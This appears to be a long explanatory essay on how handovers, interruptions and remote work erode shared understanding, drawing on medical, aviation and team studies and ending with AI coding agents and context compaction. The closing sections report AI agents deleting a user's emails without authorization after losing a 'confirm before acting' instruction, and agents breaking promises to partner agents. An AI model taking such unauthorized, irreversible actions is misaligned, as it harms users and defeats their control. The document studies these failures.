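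*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* examined 102,156 heart operations in Ontario. Within 30 days, 6.9 percent of patients with a handover had died, compared with 2.2 percent of those without one, a ratio of about 3.1. Adjusting for differences in the patients and their operations reduced the ratio to 1.5 by one method and 1.9 by another, so those differences accounted for more than half of the apparent excess. The rest could be the effect of the handover or of unrecorded differences.

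Randomization guards against both recorded and unrecorded differences between patients. The HandiCAP trial (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centers to have a complete anesthesia handover or none during major surgery expected to last at least two hours. The outcome combined death, readmission and serious complications within 30 days, much as in the study by Jones and colleagues. It occurred in 30 percent of patients with a handover and 33 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. According to ESAIC, the European society for anesthesiology and intensive care, no participating hospital used a standardized handover protocol, so a good protocol can't explain the result.

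The trial's odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 favors the handover), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.10. At the upper limit, a handover would raise the rate of the combined outcome from 33 percent to about 35. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large increase, but it can't exclude a small one. It had too few patients to test the finding about deaths separately. For serious complications alone, the interval extended to 1.28, so the Ontario estimate of a 25 percent increase is close to its upper limit.

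The most recent review appears to contradict the trial. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined HandiCAP with 13 retrospective studies and concluded that handovers raised the risk of death or complications by 44 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the review's own table. Of the eight studies used to calculate it, five have adjusted ratios between 0.92 and 1.09, and HandiCAP's is lower still. Only Jones and colleagues' Ontario figure for deaths and one small study of colorectal surgery reach about 1.44. A simple average of the eight is about 1.1, even with the figure for deaths used in place of the whole Ontario result. The review also describes the Ontario study as single-center, although Lawson Health Research Institute's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes* shows that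 it was population-based. It seems safer not to rely on the 44 percent figure.

The large American studies in the table are more informative. One covered 121,077 operations, of which 40 percent had a handover, and found a 9 percent increase in odds. Another, with 135,810 operations and a similar share of handovers, found an 8 percent increase. HandiCAP's results are compatible with increases of that size, but a little leftover confounding could also produce them even if handovers had no effect. On present evidence, a handover during surgery probably does little harm on average.

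That conclusion shouldn't be extended to Mrs. Lind's ward. An anesthesiologist who takes over in mid-operation has one patient, whose pulse and blood pressure are on a screen, and a surgeon across the table who has been there throughout. The night doctor has many patients, mostly asleep, and their contingency plans aren't on a monitor. Better evidence for wards comes from changing the handoff. AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that nine pediatric programs had fewer preventable adverse events after introducing a structured format called I-PASS, which suggests that the earlier handoffs had caused some harm.

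### What a newcomer can catch

HandiCAP measured the net effect of handovers, which may lose information in some operations and bring a rested person with a fresh view to others. These effects could cancel out. In UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), Arora described the choice as one "between fatigue and familiarity". A tired doctor who knows the patient and a rested one who doesn't are both risky.

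A doctor who knows a patient well can overlook mistakes that a newcomer would catch. Suppose Mrs. Lind took ibuprofen at home for her knees, and the admitting doctor copied it onto her hospital drug chart with everything else. She shouldn't be getting it, because ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and worsen heart failure. The day doctor has looked at that chart a dozen times while thinking about antibiotics, and no longer really reads it. The night doctor has never seen it before, so he reads it from the top and stops the drug. *Perspectives of Patient Handover among Paramedics and Emergency Department Members* lists mistake detection among the functions of a handover, along with teaching and team cohesion.

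Evidence for how often this happens is thin. One of the studies that Zou and colleagues reviewed, covering 140,754 operations, looked separately at short breaks, when a colleague stands in and the original anesthesia provider then returns. Breaks were associated with 7 percent lower odds of death or major complications. A second look at the patient could explain that, and so could the provider's rest. But confounding can work in this direction too, because people are more likely to take a break when an operation is going smoothly. A direct test would have to record what newcomers ask and what they find. A study described in HealthManagement (2013) partly does this. Researchers recorded 77 nurse handovers, counted each nurse's questions, and had an experienced nurse code the patients' clinical problems from the preceding 48 hours of records.

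A newcomer catches an error only by checking something independently. If the day doctor's sheet had included the line "home medicines reviewed and continued", the night doctor might have accepted the ibuprofen along with everything else. A printed sheet preserves mistakes as well as facts, and a mistake looks better established each time a doctor passes it on.

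## How interruptions cause forgotten and repeated steps

People can also lose track of a task they never hand over. Suppose a nurse is giving Mrs. Lind a new antibiotic because the first one didn't work. The ward phone rings after the nurse has checked the label and hung the bag, but before she has opened the clamp on the line, started the pump and signed the chart.

When the phone rings, she may take a few seconds to answer. Psychologists call those seconds the interruption lag, and they are her last chance to note which step she is on. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the five-minute call and her next action on the antibiotic. She may correctly open the clamp. She may instead repeat a step by checking the label again, which does no harm, though repeating an injection could. Or she may skip a step and sign the chart while the clamp is still shut.

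Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were carrying out plans for solving simple puzzles. The longer participants had set a goal aside, the longer they took to retrieve it, and more complex interruptions also slowed them down. A slow return isn't always a bad sign, because a nurse who pauses may be tracing the line from the bag to the patient.

### Why goals fade

Many theories of problem solving treated goals as a stack of plates. A person puts a new goal on top, finishes it, takes it off and finds the old one underneath, intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, rejected this picture. In their model a goal is an ordinary memory, which fades with time and competes with other memories. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. The formula for activation is:

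m = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has thought of the goal, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. If the nurse thinks of the goal "get this antibiotic running" 10 times in 20 seconds, its activation is ln(10 ÷ √20), or about 0.8. If the nurse then spends 300 seconds on the phone without thinking of it, n is still 10 but T is 320, and the activation falls to ln(10 ÷ √320), or about -0.6.

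Altmann and Trafton set the retrieval threshold at zero, and a search of memory doesn't find a goal whose activation is below it. With 10 uses, activation reaches zero when T is 100, so the nurse's goal would cross the threshold 80 seconds into the call. The model also adds random noise to activation from moment to moment, so the chance of recall falls gradually. With the amount of noise in their simulation, a single attempt to recall the goal would succeed about 94 percent of the time before the call and about 13 percent after it.

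The short formula assumes that a person's uses of the goal are spread evenly over its lifetime, but the nurse's uses all came in the first 20 seconds. The fuller equation that Altmann and Trafton started from weights each use by how long ago it happened. If her uses before the call were evenly spaced, that equation gives about 0.7 at the start of the call and about -1.3 at the end. The short formula therefore understates how much she forgets during a long break.

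Even if a goal clears the threshold, a newer goal may be stronger. If the caller asks her to find a bed for another patient, and she thinks of that 10 times in five seconds, the new goal's activation is about 1.5. When she hangs up, she is likely to look for a bed.

### How cues bring a goal back

In the model, an old goal can become more active than newer ones only with help from a cue, which is something the person associates with that goal. If the sight of the antibiotic bag added 1 (an invented number) to the goal's activation, the activation would rise from about -0.6 to 0.4. The chance that one attempt clears the threshold would then rise from 13 percent to about 80 percent.

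A cue works only if the person notices it when returning to the task and had already linked it to the goal before leaving. Altmann and Trafton therefore consider the interruption lag critical. If the nurse looks at the closed clamp while the phone rings and thinks "open that next", the clamp can remind her later. A bag she passes every few minutes for other reasons is a weaker cue, because it also brings other goals to mind.

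Thoughts can be cues as well as objects, which helps explain why people leave the original in the photocopier or their card in the cash machine. Wanting the copies keeps the related steps active. Once someone has the copies, that want is gone, so the last step, removing the original, loses its cue. Signing a chart after the drug is running is the same kind of step.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must keep several unfinished moves in mind. Players formed a new goal about every seven seconds. At that pace, the model predicts that players do best if they spend one to two seconds memorizing each goal, because a goal fades too soon if they spend less time on it and interferes with later goals if they spend more. Players actually took 2.4 seconds per goal on moves that required planning, enough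 time to memorize a goal and work out the next one. Altmann and Trafton call this a ballpark prediction. They also had no direct evidence that players used the disks as cues, only a simulation showing that the puzzle could be solved that way.

### A few seconds are enough

The nurse's call lasted five minutes, but much shorter interruptions also cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a choice about characters on a screen. At U, for example, the student reported whether a character was underlined or italic. After L, the student went back to U. Anyone who can spell the word knows the order, so a student who did a step out of order had lost their place.

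About every six steps, the screen changed and students had to type a few characters before continuing. In one experiment, these interruptions took 4.4 seconds on average. Right after them, students chose the wrong step 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent on later steps. In another experiment, the interruptions took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, and the error rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. In later experiments with this task and others, participants also made more errors after interruptions.

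Interruptions made students more likely to choose the wrong step, but only on the first step afterward. If they chose the right step, they were no worse at carrying it out. Students also hardly slowed down, taking 3.0 seconds to respond instead of 2.7 after the longer interruptions and showing no measurable delay after the shorter ones. Someone watching would therefore have had little reason to suspect that a student had lost their place.

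After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, but skipping was more common during uninterrupted work. Altmann and colleagues suggest that people repeat a step when they don't remember doing it, and skip one when a later step has already become active in memory. Repeating the last step was also the most common error in a separate laboratory task on a simulated stock-trading screen.

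Fading over time can't be the whole explanation, because a 2.8-second interruption lasts no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues propose that the current step normally keeps the next one active in memory, and that an interruption stops this by drawing attention elsewhere. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

In most earlier experiments, by contrast, people resumed the task more slowly after an interruption but made no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues think the displays in many of those experiments held more information, so people could take the time to work out where they had been. In UNRAVEL, the screen looks much the same after every step, whereas a hospital drip shows some of what the nurse has done. Interruptions can also reduce errors in dull work by making people more alert. The experiment's error rates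 therefore don't apply to a ward, but its results make it hard to argue that a question is harmless just because it is quick.

### Forgetting to do something later

Prospective memory is remembering to do a deferred action at the right moment without being asked. The nurse could probably say that the clamp has to be open if someone asked her, but nothing prompts her to think of it. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, extended the 2002 model to such tasks and fitted it to a classic experiment from 1990. Fitting known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones, but the fit suggests that deferred and interrupted actions may depend on the same kind of memory.

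Key Dismukes, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues studied the problem in airline cockpits. Pilots carry out many steps from habit, without forming a separate intention for each one. The previous step, or the point the flight has reached, brings the next step to mind. If a radio call makes a pilot put off a step, the usual cue has passed by the time he is free, and the cues around him now prompt later steps. Experience doesn't protect him much, because the habit that makes him quick depends on the usual order.

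Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit on August 16, 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, movable parts of the wings that add lift at low speed. The first officer normally set them early in the taxi to the runway. At about that time, the controller assigned the crew a different runway, and the first officer had to get new weather information and check that the plane could use the new runway. The captain then missed a turn while taxiing.

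The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended. An alarm should also have warned them, but it had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Both pilots died, so nobody can establish what they were thinking. An interruption when they would usually have set the flaps is a plausible explanation, and it fits what Dismukes and his colleagues describe.

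A checklist is supposed to catch this kind of omission by listing the flaps, so the crew doesn't have to think of them unprompted. But somebody has to remember to start the checklist, and on Flight 255 the disrupted taxi that interfered with setting the flaps could also have removed the cue to start it. A pilot who stops halfway through a list can also resume at the wrong line, as the students did. A list works better when it records progress, for example with a mark against each finished item, and when something outside the crew's memory prompts them to begin it. The nurse could similarly leave the unsigned chart on top of the pump as a reminder.

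### Interrupted nurses

For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 nurses prepare and give drugs on six wards at two Sydney hospitals, then compared what they saw with the patients' charts. Each interruption was associated with about 12 percent more procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and about 13 percent more clinical errors, such as giving a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error doubled with four interruptions.

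Observation alone can't show that the interruptions caused the errors. A patient who is getting worse may need more drugs, which creates more chances for error, and may also draw more questions from relatives and doctors. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* avoided this problem by using a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where the researchers decided when to interrupt. Significantly more nurses made errors when they were interrupted than when they worked undisturbed.

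The same researchers then tested aids for interrupted nurses, which they had developed through participatory design. When nurses had to verify the volume of drug in a syringe, 16 of 18 made errors without the aids and 11 of 19 with them. When they had to verify the volume programmed into a pump, the figures were 17 of 18 and 11 of 19. The groups were small, and more than half the nurses still made errors with the aids, but the results suggest that a workplace can reduce the errors that interruptions cause without preventing the interruptions.

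Hospitals have put more effort into prevention, often by having nurses wear a vest that says "do not interrupt". Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, randomly assigned four of eight wards in an Adelaide hospital to use vests along with other measures. Interruptions unrelated to the drugs fell by about 15 per 100 drug administrations compared with the other wards. Nurses complained that the vests were hot and cumbersome, and fewer than half wanted the program to become hospital policy. The trial did not measure harm to patients. According to pslhub's summary of the trial, a hospital has to weigh the size of the reduction and its likely effect on errors against the costs and other measures.

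A larger French trial did count errors. In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) compared 14 hospital units that used vests and a poster with 15 that didn't. They found errors in 7.1 percent of the doses they checked in the vest units and 6.2 percent in the others, a difference that chance could explain. Interruptions affected 15 percent of doses with vests and 21 percent without, but they concluded that the vests had no effect on interruptions either. Nurses wore the vests for 90 percent of doses, so refusal to wear them can't explain the result.

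That trial gives good reason to doubt that vests prevent a large share of errors. It can't rule out a small benefit, since Berdot and colleagues designed it to detect a 45 percent drop. Also, the most common error in both groups was giving a drug in the wrong form, which has no obvious connection with losing one's place. Even so, the trial found no association between interruptions and errors, which is hard to reconcile with the Sydney results.

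*Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a more favorable study, in which vests reduced interruptions by 75 percent and drug errors by 66 percent. The paper also reports that some hospitals stopped using vests because they feared suggesting that nurses shouldn't be "bothered", and that people may return to old habits. In the neonatal units described in *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, nurses wore their vests only 4.8 percent of the time, even though annual audits checked whether they did. Given the randomized evidence, a hospital shouldn't expect a vest alone to improve drug safety much.

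### What a partner assumes

When someone forgets a deferred step, their partner usually assumes it was done. If an interruption makes the nurse forget to open the clamp before signing Mrs. Lind's chart, the night doctor sees a full bag on the stand and a signature beside the order. He reasonably infers that the earlier steps are complete because the signature normally comes last, but the interruption has changed that sequence.

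Asking the nurse whether the antibiotic is running may not help, although it would in a fundamental common ground breakdown. She may believe that she opened the clamp, so she would say yes. The doctor can find out only by looking at the line or the pump. Otherwise the first sign of the missed step may be a fever at dawn, which would puzzle both of them.

If the phone had rung a minute later, she might have started the drug and then forgotten to sign for it. A colleague who saw the blank space could reasonably have given a second dose. One person's lapse of memory can lead to either a missed step or a repeated one, depending on what others can see. The risk grows if a colleague or AI agent keeps working during the interruption, because the person who returns has missed new events as well as forgotten old ones.

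Some interruptions carry an update that a partner needs, so it would be a mistake to try to stop them all. The resident's page to the attending anesthesiologist was one of these, and so was the message about the new runway on Flight 255. Aviation's 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule allows for such interruptions. At critical moments such as takeoff and landing, it bars only activities that the safe operation of the flight doesn't require, though *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes it as removing all interruptions.

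Wards similarly need to distinguish interruptions they can cut from those that are urgent. In the Adelaide trial, few interruptions concerned the drug the nurse was giving, so hospitals could cut many of the rest. But a message about another patient may be more urgent than the drug. The caller knows how urgent the message is but not what the nurse is in the middle of. The nurse doesn't know how urgent it is, but she can ask whether it can wait half a minute. If it can, she can open the clamp and start the pump before she listens.

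## How distributed and asynchronous work erodes common ground

The caller who interrupted the nurse couldn't see what she was doing. A colleague at the bedside could have seen her hand on the clamp and waited a few seconds. People in the same room pick up this kind of information without asking, and they lose most of it when they work in different places or at different hours.

### What people in one room can see

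Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, call this workspace awareness, an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace. They had in mind groups of two to five people around a table or whiteboard, and the software that imitates one. They sorted what such people keep track of into questions:

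| | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Is anyone here? Who is doing that? | Who was here, and when? |
| What | What are they doing, to which object, and toward what goal? | What has a person been doing? |
| Where | Where are they working and looking? What can they see and reach? | Where has a person been? |
| How and when | | How did this object get into this state? When did that happen? |

They left out the future because software can show what people have done and are doing, but what they will do next must be inferred.

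People find the answers in three places, one of which is their partners' bodies. When a captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement, though the captain isn't trying to tell him anything. In a study of flight crews that Gutwin and Greenberg cite, pilots spent over 60 percent of their time looking across at a partner's display while the partner was using it.

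The objects people work on are another source. An air traffic controller who handles departures can't watch everything the arrivals controller does, but she can see a plane's status on her screen change from "approaching" to "landed". The third source is deliberate communication, including conversations that others overhear and remarks addressed to nobody, such as "I'm going to cut this article" from someone laying out a newspaper.

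Partners who work at a distance get less from the first two sources, so they have to put into words what they would otherwise have seen. Gutwin and Greenberg give the example of two people using an electronic whiteboard who have scrolled to different parts of the same drawing, so neither can tell what the other is working on without asking. It is also harder at a distance to choose a good moment to ask. Traders who shared a dealing room timed their remarks for when a colleague had finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch.

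### What email, chat and shared documents lack

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, which they call constraints, although each is something a medium may allow. The columns for conversation, email and chat follow their 1991 classification, and the chat column uses their entry for keyboard conferencing. The last column applies their definitions to a medium they didn't cover.

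| Property | Face to face | Email | Chat | Shared document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: partners share the same surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
| Visibility: they can see each other | yes | no | no | no |
| Audibility: they can hear each other | yes | no | no | no |
| Cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as the sender produces it | yes | no | yes | only if both have it open |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | yes | no | no | only if both have it open |
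| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewability: partners can look back at a message | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Revisability: a sender can revise privately first | no | yes | partly | only if the partner is away |

Chat has advantages over email only while both people are at their keyboards, because a message that isn't read until morning works much like an email.

Clark and Brennan predict that partners will use the grounding techniques that take the least joint effort in a given medium. A spoken "okay" takes little effort because the listener can time it to a particular phrase, whereas a typed one may interrupt the other typist. Changing speakers by email is a little like starting a new conversation, so people try to do more in each turn. The reader of a long email then has to remember what it answers and imagine the circumstances in which the sender wrote it.

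A sent email stays fixed, so both partners can return to the same words, but a shared document can change after one of them has read it. Like the conch shell on Clark's beach, the document is an object both people can look at, but they look at it at different times. Seeing the text today doesn't show a reader that its author still stands by it.

### A plan that one partner has abandoned

Suppose Ines and Tom are planning a training day for 40 people. Ines works on the shared plan in the mornings and Tom in the evenings. On Monday they agree to use a hospital hall. On Tuesday morning Ines learns that the hall will be closed for repairs, so she decides to hold the event online and starts a new page called "Online version". She leaves the hall page unchanged in case some of the text is useful. That evening Tom opens the hall page from a bookmark. It looks the same as it did on Monday, so he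 spends three hours arranging lunch and drawing a seating plan.

Tom had no sign of Ines's decision. He couldn't see her, the page he was working on hadn't changed, and she hadn't sent a message because she thought the new page made everything obvious. On Wednesday she finds pages of new detail about a hall she has given up, and she may well conclude that Tom read her new plan and overruled her.

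A change history might not have helped Tom. People can abandon a plan without editing its page, so the hall page's history would show no edits since Monday, just as he would expect if the plan were settled. An automatic notice about the new page would have helped only if Tom had read it and guessed that the new page replaced the old one. A better safeguard is a line at the top of the hall page, such as "Dropped, hall closed, see online version", because anyone still relying on the old plan will look there. Adding it would take Ines ten seconds, but she has little reason to think of it because she no longer uses that page.

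### Thirteen dispersed teams

Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, followed 13 student teams through a project of this kind. Each team had two of her own graduate students from George Mason University in Virginia, two from Texas Christian University, and two from a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. They had seven weeks to devise an internet business and write a plan for it. Cramton used 1,649 emails, transcripts of online chats and 26 papers by her students to work out what each person had known whenever conflict or confusion arose. She found five kinds of failure:

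1. Members didn't pass on or remember facts about one another's circumstances (10 teams). Some vanished for spring break without warning. One did warn her teammates, and they still sent her urgent requests while she was away.
2. Information reached some members and not others (12 teams), often because of a wrong address.
3. Members differed over which part of a message mattered (9 teams). One student asked for a website change in a postscript, and the recipient later insisted he had never heard of it.
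4. Some members got information sooner than others (8 teams), for example because they could read email at home and their partners couldn't.
5. Members were unsure what a partner's silence meant, or misread it (all 13 teams).

Students often blamed a colleague's character for problems that circumstances had caused. One student, Paul, had left his teammate Don off his mailing list, so Don received none of the six emails that Paul thought he had sent to the whole team. Paul then spent several hours finding a chat room for the team. When Don proposed a different one, Paul thought Don resented his initiative. Don had good reason to think that Paul was doing nothing. Paul eventually found the mistake, but in his paper he still described the episode as a power struggle.

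In another team, the American members miscalculated the time difference with Portugal by an hour, so their Portuguese partners joined online meetings and found nobody. The confusion lasted two weeks, and one member blamed the missed meetings on his partners' "unwillingness to work". Hostile factions formed in seven of the 13 teams. Some students refused to send work to partners at another site or to put those partners' names on the finished project.

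Cramton explains this with research showing that people tend to attribute someone's behavior to personality when they know little about that person's situation, and more so when they have a lot to keep track of. Klein and colleagues describe the same reaction after a coordination surprise. Cramton's explanation is plausible, but she had no teams working in one place for comparison, so she couldn't tell how much of the blaming was due to distance. She also picked out episodes of trouble and did most of the interpretation herself.

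The failures had no clear relationship with the teams' grades and seemed to hurt relationships more than the work. More communication didn't reliably help, either. The team that sent the most email got along best, but some of its members thought their wish for harmony had kept them from criticizing weak ideas. Three teams that earned high grades without forming factions kept their exchanges businesslike and tended to give distant partners the benefit of the doubt. *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem* (Koppman and Gupta, 2014) similarly describes how workers in a distributed product team coped with missing common ground by developing practices as they went along.

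*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang et al., 2022) analyzed the emails, calls, messages and meetings of 61,182 American Microsoft employees before and after the company sent everyone home in 2020. Employees who had already been working remotely served as a comparison group, to separate the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic. Remote work made contacts more static, reduced the ties between different parts of the company, and shifted communication from live conversation toward email and instant messages. The data don't measure what people understood, but remote workers spent less of their time with colleagues in other groups, who are the most likely to know something different.

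### What silence can mean

In Cramton's teams, silence meant at various times that a person agreed, strongly disagreed or didn't care. It could also mean that the person was away, was busy, had a broken connection, hadn't noticed the question, hadn't realized that anyone wanted an answer, or didn't know how to raise a delicate subject. People in the same room can rule out several of these explanations by looking at each other, but someone who gets no reply to an email can't tell whether the recipient has even noticed it, which is the first rung of Clark's ladder.

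Silence is weaker evidence of agreement over email than in a meeting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a partner would agree with a proposal. In a meeting, people who agree say so half the time, and people who object speak up 90 percent of the time. If the partner says nothing, the chance of agreement rises to 92 percent. Now suppose the proposal is emailed and 20 percent of emails go unread. Readers who agree still say so half the time, but 40 percent of those who object keep quiet because the objection is awkward to put in writing. Silence then raises the chance of agreement only to 73 percent, so the sender learns almost nothing from it.

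Lisa, a Portuguese student in one of the teams, suggested a business idea. Her American partners discussed it by email without copying her in, and called it creative but too complex. She heard nothing until the team held a vote, which her idea lost. When she and her Portuguese partner went quiet, the Americans at first took it for consent. They eventually asked, and the reply was "Yes we are still (here), but you had decided everything".

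The students in Cramton's study grew suspicious when several days passed without a reply. Clark and Brennan thought email delays did no harm because they aren't noticeable, which may be true of shorter delays, such as the hour a writer spends polishing a message. The students also made silence more likely by ending messages with "any thoughts?" while expecting everyone to answer promptly. A question addressed to one person, with a deadline, leaves less to interpret. "I'll book it on Friday unless you object" is riskier, because a partner who never opens the message seems to agree.

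### Awareness displays and their price

Software can restore some of the information people lose when they work apart. In *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability* (1998), Gutwin and Greenberg gave pairs of people a miniature overview of a shared workspace. One version showed only the user's own position, and the other also showed where the partner was and what the partner was doing. With the fuller version, which people strongly preferred, pairs were faster in two of three kinds of task and communicated more efficiently in one. The partners were working at the same time, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a display would help Ines and Tom.

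Displays and notifications also take attention, and every notice about a partner's edit is an interruption. Cramton would ideally send everyone the same information, but she acknowledges the volume could be overwhelming. Designers can reduce the volume by leaving out what people already know. For instance, if each person always works in the same part of the document, displaying their locations adds little.

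The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because the information that helps a partner coordinate also helps a supervisor monitor people. Navigation teams on navy ships talk on an open circuit, so members can learn from more experienced colleagues and monitor junior ones. A document that shows every keystroke can likewise be used for both coordination and monitoring. People who know that others can watch them draft may do their rough work somewhere private, and then the display no longer accurately shows what they are doing.

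### AI agents in one workspace

Developers now run several AI agents on the same software at once. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites data on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from such agents, 79 percent of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of agents coordinate when each works on its own copy of the same code. Its 652 tasks were based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features, which were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time, and they succeeded only if their changes merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

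Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Both models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for newer ones. The single agent could also see all of its edits, so part of the gap may come from the separate workspaces rather than poor cooperation skills.

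Messages took up as much as 20 percent of the agents' steps. They reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve overall success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code based on incompatible assumptions. When Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, they traced 26 percent to poor communication, such as an unanswered question about which approach to take. In another 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. More messages wouldn't fix the problem in the largest group, 42 percent, where an agent had received a clear account of its partner's work and proceeded as if that work didn't exist.

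Some incompatible changes merge without warning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes it faster by keeping copies of recent prices, and changes the existing update function to delete a copy whenever its price changes. Like Tom, another agent is working from an out-of-date version. It adds a function that updates many prices at once. Each change works alone. Together, they can leave a customer seeing a price of 100 after it has dropped to 80, because the second agent's function doesn't delete the copies.

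Xia and colleagues produced such failures in 97 percent of runs on tasks they built to cause them. A short message describing the other agent's finished change prevented the failure in 82 percent of runs. But on tasks from 417 pairs of real, accepted pull requests, they found only one failure in 834 runs. Neither failure rate is an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because they designed the first set of tasks to cause failures and human reviewers had probably removed most incompatibilities from the second.

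In those experiments the helpful message described a completed change, but agents working in parallel often can't wait for a change to be completed. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares warnings with advance planning in nine scripted scenarios. Agents succeeded in one scenario without coordination, four with automatic warnings about conflicting edits, and all nine when a planner scheduled the work so that edits couldn't conflict. Warnings helped when agents worked in sequence, but each one arrived after the edit when agents worked at the same time.

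A shared record of who has taken which task can also help. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) found that such a record cut the share of work that duplicated a teammate's from 78 percent to zero. Sarkar built the tool and tested it in only nine simple scenarios, so the results need independent confirmation.

People cause the same trouble for agents when they edit the code themselves. In *SWE-Touch*, He, Zhao and Liu (2026) inserted plausible but conflicting user edits and messages while agents were working. Some agents kept the conflicting code, and others replaced it without adequately rechecking the rest of the program or testing the result.

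## How a long-running AI agent loses its instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her AI agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox. She blamed context compaction, the step in which an agent's software replaces its earlier history with a shorter version so that the work can continue. By her account, her instruction was lost in that step.

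Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set up a similar situation. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterward.

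Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37 percent) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. The second comparison is better because both groups had the same summaries and mailboxes, and only the reminder differed.

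For the user, losing the instruction this way is a fundamental common ground breakdown, in which the agent's steady progress looks like understanding.

### How compaction works

A language model doesn't remember its previous calls. Each time the agent's software calls the model, it sends the working history again, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of the tools it has used. The history grows with every step until it nears the limit of the context window. Most agents then do the following:

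1. The software detects that the history has reached a threshold, typically 90 to 95 percent of the window.
2. It asks the model to summarize the work so far.
3. It starts a fresh history with the summary, a request to continue, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's fixed instructions.
4. The model works from this history until it fills up again, then summarizes the old summary together with the newer work.

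The full transcript often still exists on disk, but the model no longer receives it. The agent loses anything the summary omits unless it is also stored somewhere the agent will look. If one summary leaves out a rule, the model has nothing to restore it from when it writes the next one.

Software could avoid this by going back to the full transcript every time, but that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing. The software would have to do this again for each new question.

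When the agent writes a summary, it has to predict what its successor will need, like the day doctor filling in her handoff sheet. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the loss is more complete than the fading of goals in Altmann and Trafton's model, because the successor has no trace of the instruction for a cue to bring back.

### Which instructions disappear

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted these losses on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must write its own version of a program it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or derive the new program from the old one. These rules appear only in the user's first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if the summary repeats them. The request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

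Even so, an average of 0.92 of the three rules was missing from the first summary. By the tenth compaction the figure was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65. A language model did the counting. A researcher who checked 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts mostly agreed with it, and where they differed, the model had usually been too generous. The models that wrote the summaries differed widely:

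| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

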